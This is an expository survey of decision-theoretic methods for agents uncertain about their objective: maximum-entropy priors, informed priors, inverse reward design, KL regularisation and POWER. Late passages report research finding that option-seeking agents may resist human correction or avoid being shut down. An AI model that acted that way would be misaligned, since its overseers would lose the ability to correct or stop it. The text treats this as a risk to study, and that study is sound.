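# Priors over utility functions for agents uncertain about their objectives

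## The decision problem of an agent unsure of its objective

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. In its standard form, the agent knows what it wants and lacks only facts about the world. A smaller literature in statistics, economics and artificial intelligence covers agents that know they should serve some measure of value but do not know which one. Examples are a travel assistant booking a flight for a client it has barely met and a language model learning from a limited sample of people's ratings.

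Four recommendations recur for an agent unsure of its objective, and all use the same few definitions. The agent can spread its belief over the possible utility functions as evenly as its information allows, and maximise their average. It can build what it knows about the people it serves into its starting beliefs. It can take a penalty for departing from behaviour that those people already trust, or it can draw its action at random from the better part of that behaviour.

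### Utility, expected utility and policies

A utility function $U$ gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person in question prefers. Since an action $a$ may lead to several outcomes $s$, the agent scores it by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

$$EU(a,U)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,U(s).$$

Utilities give more information than a ranking of outcomes. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes the usual way to find them. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

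The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, much as it is with temperature scales. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number $k$ and adding a constant $c$ changes every expected utility from $EU$ to $k\,EU+c$, which preserves the order of the actions and of all gambles over them. With $k=2$ and $c=1$, for example, three actions worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 become worth 2.8, 2.2 and 1.8, and both lists represent the same preferences.

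A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For an agent that faces one situation and may randomise, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action. The trusted policy, $\pi_0$, is one that people have reason to think is acceptable on average, for instance because it matches what competent people already do.

### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose now that the agent can list some candidate utility functions $U_1,\dots,U_n$, each a hypothesis about what it ought to maximise. Its prior is the set of credences $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that it gives them before it has evidence; they add up to 1. The standard Bayesian recipe is to form the average utility

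$$\bar U=\sum_i p_i U_i$$

and take the action for which it is highest in expectation.

A case from Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, shows the rule at work. An assistant has to book a flight for its owner, Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. Her words suggest a utility function that subtracts 1 for each dollar and 9 for each hour, and her past bookings suggest the reverse. Let the assistant give each candidate a credence of one half:

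| Flight | Candidate from her words | Candidate from her bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The averaging rule picks the $2 flight, which neither candidate ranks first. This compromise is sensible if the assistant must book immediately. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would prefer that the assistant keep all four flights as options and check with Alice before booking.

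The case for averaging over candidate objectives extends the case for maximizing expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes as the orthodox rule for choice under uncertainty. The plainest argument for that rule, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out, carries over to uncertain values fairly easily. It holds that a good rule should consider everything an act might bring about, not just the best, worst or most likely outcomes, and should weight each possibility in proportion to its probability. An agent that adopted only its most probable candidate would ignore the others, even if there were a 49 percent chance that one of them was correct.

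Another argument for the averaging rule starts from the usual axioms of rational preference, such as that the agent can compare any two options. Houlding applies these axioms under each candidate separately to get the utility functions $U_i$, then applies them again to gambles whose prizes are themselves utility values, which yields the averaging rule. The second step requires the agent to compare prizes such as "a banana, if I turn out to love bananas" and "an apple, if I turn out to be indifferent to apples", in gambles that nobody could ever play, because nobody can choose what their true preferences are. The candidates must also share a common scale, which the axioms do not supply by themselves.

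The rule is cheap to compute, too. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that expected utility is linear in the utility function. As long as the chance of each outcome does not depend on which candidate is true, the order of the two averages can therefore be swapped:

$$\sum_i p_i\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,U_i(s)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid a)\,\bar U(s).$$

Only the mean of the prior matters for a single decision. An assistant unsure which of the two readings of Alice is right books the same flight as one certain that she minds a dollar and an hour equally, at 5 points each. Uncertainty does not by itself make an averaging agent more careful, which is a large part of why people have looked for alternatives.

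An agent that faces several decisions and can learn between them may do better by first choosing an option with lower expected utility. Houlding's running example is a shopper who knows apples well but has never eaten a banana. Suppose that an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and that a banana is worth either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal credence. For one lunch, the banana's expected value is 0.55, so she should buy the apple. Over two lunches, apples bring 1.2 in total. If she tries the banana first, she expects 0.55 on the first day and 0.75 on the second, when she can choose the fruit she knows she prefers. That totals 1.30, so she should start with the banana.

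The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced this approach in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". They wanted to describe consumers who learn from experience how much they like a product, and thought it might help explain fads. Houlding accepts the rule as advice but doubts this explanation of fads, which more plausibly come from real changes in taste. Adaptive utility assumes that true preferences are fixed and only beliefs about them change.

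Computer scientists later applied the same idea to machines that decide on a person's behalf. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) observed that a person's utility function often can't be fully known. Their system holds a probability distribution over utility functions and asks the single question with the greatest expected value. Boutilier objected that such a system can stop too early, because two questions together may change the best decision when neither would alone, and recast the questioning as a planning problem. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) named the decision rule for its two averages, one over outcomes and one over utility functions, and warned that its decisions are sensitive to how each utility function is written down.

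### Whether the bridge will hold, and whether the owner wants one

A contractor has to decide whether to build a footbridge over a stream while the landowner is away. The contractor does not know whether the bank will bear the weight or whether the owner wants a bridge there at all. Test loads can answer the first question, but neither they nor building the bridge and seeing it stand can answer the second.

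Houlding distinguishes the "state of nature", which determines what a decision will lead to, from the "state of mind", which determines how much that result is worth but has no causal influence on it. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a technical note about an AI unsure of its goals, builds the same asymmetry into its model, in which the AI's actions can change the outcome but not which "morality" (the note's word for a hypothesis about the right preferences) is correct.

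The two unknowns can still be correlated. Houlding imagines a cake shop whose owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like. A customer who thinks she probably prefers carrot cake then has some reason to expect carrot cake on the counter, even though her preference did not cause it to be there.

The distinction between uncertainty about values and uncertainty about facts is easy to lose in a formal model. Fallenstein and Stiennon use a single prior over possible worlds, in which each world specifies both the ordinary facts and the correct morality. They also consider goals of the form "do what we would have decided if we were smarter and had thought for longer", which make a question about values look like a question of fact. An averaging agent then uses the same arithmetic for the doubtful owner as for the doubtful bank. It is unclear whether it should, because the arithmetic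 was worked out for cases like the bank, where experience eventually shows who was right.

The four methods differ in how they handle this second kind of ignorance, which is about the owner's wishes or, for an AI system, what its designers want it to achieve. A maximum-entropy agent spreads its credence over all the wishes it can list. An agent with an informed prior shifts those credences according to what it knows about this owner. KL regularisation and quantilisation can start from one estimate of the owner's wishes, so they do not need a list of candidates. They allow for error in that estimate by keeping the contractor close to what trusted contractors do.

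Such an estimate is a proxy, meaning the utility that the agent optimises, which may differ from the true utility. The average $\bar U$ is also a proxy whenever the agent is unsure of its objective. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies the term to the reward scores used to train language models, because developers estimate them from a finite set of human preferences. The scores are therefore imperfect, and hard optimisation tends to exploit the imperfections.

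### Entropy and divergence

To spread credence "as evenly as the information allows", an agent needs a measure of evenness. The usual one is entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ of a prior is zero when one candidate utility function has all the credence and largest when all candidates have equal credence. With two candidates, $H=\ln 2\approx 0.69$ when each has credence 0.5, and $H\approx 0.33$ when the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. The maximum-entropy prior has the highest $H$ among the priors that fit the stated constraints. For a finite list of candidates with no constraints, it is the uniform prior.

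Staying close to a trusted policy calls for a measure of distance between two policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the agent's policy and the trusted policy give to an action, where the average runs over the actions that the agent itself takes:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the agent always takes an action that the trusted policy takes one time in fifty, the divergence is $\ln 50\approx 3.91$; if the trusted policy never takes that action, it is infinite. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two policies generally changes its value. A KL-regularised agent maximises its expected utility minus $\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gans writes $\lambda$ for $\beta$.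 A quantiliser instead samples from the trusted policy restricted to its best fraction $q$, as ranked by estimated utility.

### Three actions and two candidates

One small example is enough to show where the methods part. The agent has three actions and two candidate utility functions, A and B:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy $\pi_0$ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
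| Candidate A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The numbers come from Gans, who uses them to model a flawed reward. The actions there are three possible outputs of a language model, and $\pi_0$ is how often the model produces each one before developers train it on human feedback. Row A is the true acceptability of each output. Row B is a spurious score for a feature that the preference data happen to reward although it has no real tie to acceptability. Gans's flawed reward mixes the two, with weight 0.6 on A. The example here adapts this setup by treating the rows as rival candidates for what the designers value. In Gans's model A is right by definition and B is a mistake, whereas here the agent does not know which is right. The example also assumes that a point of A is worth the same as a point of B.

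The candidates rank the actions in opposite orders. Action 3, which the trusted policy almost never takes, is the worst of the three if A is right, but is worth more than three times as much as the next best if B is right.

An agent that followed the trusted policy would have an expected utility of $0.49\times0.9+0.49\times0.6+0.02\times0.4=0.743$ if A is right, and 0.265 if B is right. The best single action would give 0.9 under A and 1.0 under B, so the trusted policy suits A much better than B. This may be because the people who shaped the policy hold A's values, or only because they have hardly ever tried Action 3. These figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

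## Maximum-entropy priors and maximising the average

So far, the three-action example has not specified how much credence the agent should give to A and to B. If it has no evidence either way, one half each seems natural. The maximum-entropy principle makes this a general rule and extends it to agents that have some evidence.

### The argument for adding nothing

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, based the maximum-entropy principle on the consistency requirement that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Usually many priors fit the information, so choosing one requires a further rule. Jaynes chose the prior with the highest entropy because it "assumes the least" about what remains unknown. A more concentrated prior would favour some candidate utility functions for no reason the agent could give.

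The maximum-entropy method can use only information that Jaynes calls testable, meaning that one can check whether any proposed prior agrees with it. A known average is testable, but a remark that Alice seems rather impatient is not. Suppose her travel assistant considers three candidate utility functions, which value an hour of her time at \$1, \$2 or \$3, and takes the average for similar clients, \$2.50, as the mean of its prior. The maximum-entropy prior with that mean has credences of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Each is about 2.3 times the one before, because constraining an average always gives weights of the form $e^{\lambda x}$, where $x$ is here the dollar value of an hour. Without the constraint on the mean, each candidate would have a credence of one third.

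Jaynes also gave a counting argument. Suppose that a random process picks one of $n$ values, $M$ times over, and that value $i$ comes up $m_i$ times. The number of sequences that produce these counts is

$$W=\frac{M!}{m_1!\cdots m_n!},$$

and for large $M$ the logarithm of $W$, divided by $M$, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore matches the frequencies that can come about in the most ways. With ten draws from two values, 252 sequences give an even split and only 10 give nine of the first and one of the second.

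This second argument applies better to crystals and dice than to designers, who have one set of values rather than repeated draws from a process. Jaynes held that the principle does not need a repeatable process. So for an agent unsure of its objective, the case for the principle rests mostly on the demand for consistency.

In the three-action example the agent has two candidates and no constraints, so the maximum-entropy prior assigns probability one half to each. The average utilities of the actions are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70. The agent takes Action 3, which the trusted policy takes only one time in fifty.

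### A worst-case guarantee for forecasters

A different defence comes from game theory. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) consider a decision maker who must announce a credence for every possibility. She incurs the logarithmic loss, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the credence she gave to the true possibility. With two candidates, if she announces one half for each, she loses $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whichever is true. If she announces 0.9 and 0.1, she loses 0.11 if the first is true and 2.30 if the second is.

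To prove this in general, suppose the truth comes from a distribution $P$. She does best by announcing $P$, and her expected loss is then the entropy $H(P)$. An opponent choosing $P$ to hurt her would therefore choose the maximum-entropy distribution, $P^*$. If she announces $P^*$ and the constraints fix averages, $\ln P^*$ is a linear function of the quantities averaged, so her expected loss equals $H(P^*)$ under every distribution that fits the constraints. No other announcement has a lower worst-case expected loss, because her expected loss would exceed $H(P^*)$ if the truth came from $P^*$.

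Logarithmic loss is the right measure for data compression and some kinds of repeated betting, but an agent acting for its designers has the utility of its actions at stake. Grünwald and Dawid extend their result to such cases by giving each decision problem its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss achievable against a given distribution. The worst-case prior maximises this entropy and need not be uniform.

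In the running example, let the loss be the negative of the utility and let $p$ be the credence in A. Action 1 is then worth $0.2+0.7p$ and Action 3 is worth $1-0.6p$. They are equal at $p=8/13\approx0.62$, where both are worth about 0.63 and Action 2 is worth less. At any other credence the best action is worth more, so the worst-case prior assigns A a credence of 8/13 instead of one half.

The guarantee comes from randomising between actions. An agent that takes Action 1 with probability 6/13 and Action 3 with probability 7/13 can expect 0.63 under either candidate. An agent with even credences instead takes Action 3, and gets 0.4 if A is right. So the theorem protects a forecaster who reports even credences, but not an agent that acts on them.

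Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that worst-case rules have problems of their own. They also point to an old conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating. Adding a new fact as a constraint and maximising entropy again can give different credences from updating the old prior on that fact.

### How the list of candidates changes the answer

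Suppose that a colleague of the designers notices that A comes in two versions, which differ only in some detail that hardly affects the three actions. The list now has three entries, A, A′ and B, and the maximum-entropy prior gives a third to each. Splitting B instead would push the other way:

| Candidates, with equal credence | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
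| A, A′, B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A, B, B′ | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When A is split in two, the agent takes Action 1, even though nobody has learnt anything about what the designers want. The split raises the total credence in A-like values from 1/2 to 2/3, above the 8/13 at which Action 1 overtakes Action 3. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the decision by describing one kind of value in more detail than another, perhaps only because they have thought about it more.

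This is a problem for a principle that began with the demand that equal information should lead to equal priors. Two agents could know the same things about their designers but list the candidates differently, and so act differently. Merging near-duplicates, or giving A and A′ a quarter each and B a half, could fix this, but someone would have to decide how similar two utility functions must be to count as one, and the entropy formula does not determine that.

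When the candidates form a continuum rather than a finite list, a prior is uniform only relative to a choice of coordinate. Suppose the designers' values are some blend $wA+(1-w)B$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. A uniform prior over $w$ has a mean of 1/2, so the agent takes Action 3. But the same blends can be described by $v=w^2$, and if the prior is uniform over $v$ instead, the mean of $w=\sqrt v$ is 2/3. This gives the same averages as the duplicated list, so the agent takes Action 1.

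Jaynes recognised the problem and replaced the entropy of a continuous prior with

$$H_c=-\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx,$$

where $m$ is a reference measure, which fixes how much weight each region of the space gets to begin with. The result no longer depends on the coordinate. But with no constraints, the prior that maximises $H_c$ is proportional to $m$ itself, so choosing $m$ amounts to choosing the prior for complete ignorance. When $m$ is a probability distribution, $H_c$ is minus the KL divergence of $p$ from $m$, and maximising entropy means staying as close to $m$ as the constraints permit.

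To find $m$, Jaynes looked for changes that leave a state of ignorance unchanged. In one of his examples, two people time the same random events with watches that run at different speeds, and neither knows anything about the time scale. Since they are equally ignorant, their priors for the rate of events must have the same form. The only form that stays the same when the watch changes is a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate. The method works when the problem has such a symmetry, but some problems don't. Jaynes's textbook chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012) still describes the translation of prior information into a unique prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

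Utility functions do have one candidate symmetry. An agent might know so little about its designers that swapping the names of any two outcomes would make no difference to what it believes. Its prior must then treat all outcomes alike. (Even this takes for granted that the candidates share a common scale.)

### When the agent knows nothing about its objective

If the prior treats all outcomes alike, every outcome has the same average utility. For example, if the utilities of the three actions are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each action has an average utility of 0.5, and so does the trusted policy. In a single decision, an agent that maximises average utility but knows nothing about its objective therefore has no reason to prefer one action to another, however harmful either might be.

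Independence also makes the agent a poor learner, since learning the true utility of Action 1 does not change its beliefs about Action 2. The LessWrong discussion *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* includes a similar case from Jaynes's textbook, in which a "poorly informed robot" gives equal probability to every possible sequence of coin tosses. The robot therefore keeps giving heads a probability of one half, no matter how many heads it has seen.

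An ignorant agent still has a meaningful choice between acting now and waiting if its designers may later tell it what they want. In the running example, an agent that knew which candidate was right would take Action 1 under A and Action 3 under B, for an expected utility of 0.95. Acting immediately gives 0.70. If the designers will reveal the right candidate with probability $\rho$, waiting gives $0.70+0.25\rho$ minus the utility lost to the delay. If that loss is 0.05, the agent should wait whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.2.

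*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) works out this trade-off for an agent that moves through a sequence of states. A reward function $R$ assigns a reward to each state the agent visits, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The agent has a prior over reward functions, whose average $\bar R$ plays the role of $\bar U$. The agent learns nothing about its objective until a random step $t$, when a human reveals the true reward function. From then on, the agent follows the best policy for that function.

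To value the agent's position when the news comes, they use a quantity called POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues had defined in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021):

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest discounted total reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ if it knew that $R$ was the correct reward function. POWER averages this over the prior, leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result to the size of a single reward. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

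The main theorem of Turner and colleagues is that the value of a policy, up to the moment of revelation and after it, is the sum of two terms:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward that the agent collects before it learns its objective. The second is its ability to pursue whatever objective the human then reveals. As the expected wait grows without limit, the second term becomes negligible, and the agent cannot do better than maximise $\bar R$. By contrast, when rewards are independent and identically distributed over states, $\bar R$ is the same in every state, so the first term cannot guide the agent and only preserving its ability to pursue different possible objectives matters.

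The proof also gives a practical way to plan when the human has the same chance $\rho$ of speaking at every step. The agent can treat its problem as ordinary planning with a known reward, $(1-\rho)\bar R(s)+\rho\,\mathbb E_R[V^*_R(s)]$, and a discount factor of $(1-\rho)\gamma$. The paper again justifies the constant chance by maximum entropy. If the agent knows only the average waiting time, the least concentrated distribution over waiting times is the one with a constant chance of speaking at each step.

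They tested the criterion in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal; in the other, it could bump into a pacing human. They compared an ordinary agent with one trained by attainable utility preservation, an earlier method that penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of randomly drawn goals. Each agent acted for ten steps, and its score then included how well it could still do under an objective it had not seen in training.

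Over 1,000 random objectives, the cautious agent scored higher 78 percent of the time in the crate world but only 49 percent in the other world, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. When the hidden objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points higher in one world and 495 higher in the other. When the researchers reversed that objective, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. These results show that an agent can keep its options open in such simple worlds while giving up few points, but not that the method solves the formal problem, which the researchers left for future work.

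The theory also assumes a cooperative setting, in which the human truthfully reveals the whole objective at a time the agent cannot influence. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people may, in seeking POWER, prevent them from correcting it. They also concede that the prior over objectives is hard to specify, so an agent that values options must still settle which objectives those options are meant to serve.

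### A prior about someone else's goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, an observer does not know which reward function a future agent will optimise, but the agent does. The arithmetic looks the same as for an agent uncertain about its own goal, including the independent uniform rewards that Turner, Smith and colleagues identify as the maximum-entropy distribution, but the conclusions differ. An observer who gives A and B credence one half each should expect Action 1 and Action 3 with equal probability, because an agent certain of A takes Action 1 and an agent certain of B takes Action 3. An agent that itself has those credences always takes Action 3.

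The paper's main result is that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps a range of options available. In the central example, an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left and more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, relabelling the states gives one that makes right better. Going right is therefore optimal for more reward functions than going left.

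POWER is sensitive to the prior, and an observer certain that the agent's only reward lies in a dead end would give the dead end the most POWER. But the paper proves that the tendency holds for most distributions over reward functions, so the argument doesn't rest on the even spread alone. The behaviour that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend to an agent awaiting instructions is a reason for worry here, because an agent with almost any fixed goal may gather options for itself, including the option of not being shut down.

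### Filling in one person's utility function

In decision analysis, the phrase "maximum entropy" can refer to something else again. Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, starts with a person who has stated only some of their preferences and asks which single utility function an analyst should assign to them. The entropy here measures how evenly utility rises from the worst outcome to the best. (The entropy bonus that some reinforcement-learning methods add to a policy is different from both, since it spreads out actions.)

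Abbas first puts the utility function $U(x)$ on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Its slope, $u(x)=dU/dx$, is the utility density. The slope is never negative and integrates to 1, like a probability density, so it has an entropy, $-\int u(x)\ln u(x)\,dx$. Abbas then chooses the utility function whose density has the highest entropy among those that fit the known preferences.

If the analyst knows only how a person ranks $K$ outcomes, the maximum-entropy rule adds $1/(K-1)$ to utility at each step up the ranking. Three outcomes get utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. For sums of money in a known range, the rule gives a straight-line utility function, which means the person is neutral about risk.

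In one of Abbas's examples, Kim is choosing where to hold a party and has assigned utilities to six sums of money: 0 for \$0, 0.32 for \$20, 0.57 for \$40, 0.67 for \$50, 0.95 for \$90 and 1 for \$100. The density is constant between neighbouring known points, so the utility function joins them with straight lines. Utility rises by 0.28 from \$50 to \$90, or 0.007 per dollar, which gives \$70 a utility of 0.81. Kim's actual utility function is a smooth exponential curve, which gives \$70 a utility of about 0.83. A curve-fitting method would have had to assume a shape of this kind in advance.

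When the analyst knows only how a person ranks the outcomes, Abbas's rule agrees with averaging over a prior that treats every utility function consistent with the ranking as equally likely. Both give utilities that rise in equal steps. The two methods disagree once the analyst knows more. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the person prefers the middle one for certain to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best and otherwise the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the middle one must then be worth at least 0.6. Abbas's rule assigns exactly 0.6, the permitted value closest to equal steps, whereas averaging over all values from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.8.

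Maximising entropy also causes problems when there are very many outcomes. Hadfi and Ito, in *Asymptotic Maximum Entropy Principle for Utility Elicitation under High Uncertainty*, give the example of designing an airliner with six million parts, where even two options per part produce more designs than anyone could rank. They treat such cases as having infinitely many outcomes, where entropy is no longer continuous. If a share $\ln 10/\ln n$ of the utility is spread evenly over $n$ steps and the rest is placed on the first step before them, then as $n$ grows the spread share vanishes, but the entropy tends to $\ln 10$ instead of zero. Steps too small to matter can therefore dominate the entropy that Abbas's rule maximises.

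### Absurd predictions and missing constraints

Critics object that a uniform prior over all possible goals also supports false conclusions. Most conceivable utility functions over arrangements of matter are maximised by a universe without people, perhaps a thin cloud of hydrogen and radiation. An observer who had never met a human and used this prior would have predicted with great confidence that humans would not want to survive.

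Adding data helps only in the situations the data covers. Suppose an AI system pursued its developers' goals in every situation it met in training, and the observer imposes this as a constraint. The maximum-entropy prior then fits those situations but remains evenly spread over what the system might want elsewhere, so the observer's predictions for new situations are as random as before. Real neural networks generalise to new cases, which they could not do if they treated all hypotheses alike.

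Defenders reply that a prediction can look absurd only to someone who knows something the prior leaves out. If the critic thinks that training makes a system's goals resemble those its developers rewarded, that belief is a constraint, and the critic should state it and maximise entropy again. Jaynes made the same point with an example from the history of physics. By 1900, calculations that amounted to maximising entropy were giving wrong heat capacities, and real systems always had less entropy than the theory predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful when it fails, because the failure shows that a constraint is missing.

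The reply works as a defence of the principle's logic, but it implies that the predictions depend almost entirely on the constraints, which the principle cannot supply. The physicists learned from measured heat capacities that their list of constraints was incomplete. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over its designers' possible values and then takes Action 3 may have no comparable measurement to reveal a missing constraint.

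## Priors built from what is known about the designers

An agent almost always knows something about its designers, such as the objective they wrote, the environments where they tested it and the corrections they made to the agent. Supporters of informed priors argue that the agent should base its prior on these facts instead of starting with a uniform one. Some also argue that an agent with a good enough prior can safely maximise its average utility without other constraints.

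### Favouring simple candidates

One piece of general advice is to prefer simple hypotheses. A simplicity prior halves a candidate's credence for every extra bit needed to describe it:

$$p_i\propto 2^{-\ell_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U_i$ in some fixed language. If A takes 100 bits and B takes 102, A gets four times the credence of B, or 0.8 against 0.2. The three actions then have average utilities of 0.76, 0.54 and 0.52, and the agent takes Action 1.

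This prior handles duplicates better than an even spread does. If A comes in two versions and specifying which one takes one more bit, each version gets half of A's old weight and the total stays the same. But the lengths depend on the language, and a language with a short word for whatever B rewards could make B the simpler candidate. Someone still has to choose the language, much as Jaynes had to choose a reference measure.

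Simplicity is also a doubtful guide to human values. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, points out that designers mostly worry about objectives that are too simple and omit something crucial. Any penalty on complexity, even an implicit one, gives the true utility function less credence than these objectives. If leaving out one thing people care about saves 20 bits, the truncated version starts with about a million times the credence of the full one. Evidence can't close that gap if it all comes from situations where the omitted thing was never at stake. Armstrong concludes that designers must either raise the credence of the true function somehow or, as a second best, make the agent compromise between candidates.

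### Reading a reward in the setting it was written for

The objective the designers wrote down gives more specific information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its author wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into the lava.

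Alice's function produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice therefore supports both functions equally.

To make this precise, the paper considers rewards of the form $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass, and the weights $w$ give the value of each feature. Alice writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the paths that a robot takes there when it approximately optimises $\tilde w$. If her true weights are $w^*$, the chance that she writes $\tilde w$ is

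$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\kappa\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)},\qquad Z(w^*)=\int \exp\!\big(\kappa\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(w')\big)\,dw'.$$

The number $\kappa$ (written β in the paper) measures Alice's skill at designing rewards. At $\kappa=0$ she chooses weights at random, and as $\kappa$ grows she comes closer to always choosing weights that lead to the best behaviour by her own standards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's posterior, $P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\,P(w)$. When $\tilde M$ contains no lava, every path has a lava count of zero, so the likelihood does not depend on the true weight on lava, and the robot keeps its prior belief about lava.

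The same calculation works with the three actions. Suppose the designers tested their agent where only Actions 1 and 2 were possible, and chose a reward that makes it take Action 1 over one that makes it take Action 2. With $\kappa=10$, designers who hold A would make this choice with probability $e^9/(e^9+e^6)\approx0.95$, and designers who hold B with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^3)\approx0.27$. Equal credences in A and B become 0.78 and 0.22, and the agent takes Action 1. But another candidate, C, might agree with A about Actions 1 and 2 and give Action 3 a utility of 1.0. A and C have the same likelihood however skilled the designers are, because the test didn't include Action 3.

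Computing $Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a sample of rewards. The other treats the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training as $\kappa$ expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour.

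They tested both in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise every terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. In the two hardest versions, the robot received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The designer's reward was either a linear fit to those measurements or a score based on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets.

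The researchers counted how often the robot touched lava. Robots that used inverse reward design touched it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had no label for lava. Every method did worse with the classifier, because it could mistake a lava square for a target before the robot could take any precautions.

### How the robot used its uncertainty

For the Lavaland robots, the researchers drew a sample of weights from the posterior and had the robot maximise its reward under the worst of them, usually choosing the worst weights afresh at each step. If the robot had maximised average utility instead, only the mean of the posterior would have mattered. With a prior on the lava weight centred on zero, it would have treated lava as neutral ground and driven across it.

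A worst-case rule needs a reference point because rewards have no natural zero. In the three-action example, the lowest possible utilities of Actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so a worst-case agent limited to those actions takes Action 3. If each candidate utility function is instead measured relative to what the trusted policy would achieve, which is 0.743 under A and 0.265 under B, the worst cases become −0.065, −0.143 and −0.343, and the agent takes Action 1. Subtracting a constant from a candidate changes the worst-case agent's choice here, but it never changes the choice of an agent that averages over the candidates. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, probably because the test maps usually allowed a similar path.

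Lavaland therefore supports combining an informed posterior with pessimistic planning and a familiar default. It doesn't show that a good prior alone makes averaging safe. Pessimism also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They don't expect the method to work unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no linear function of those values would match what Alice wants. The experiments also used simulated designers, and the researchers left tests with people, who make systematic mistakes, for later.

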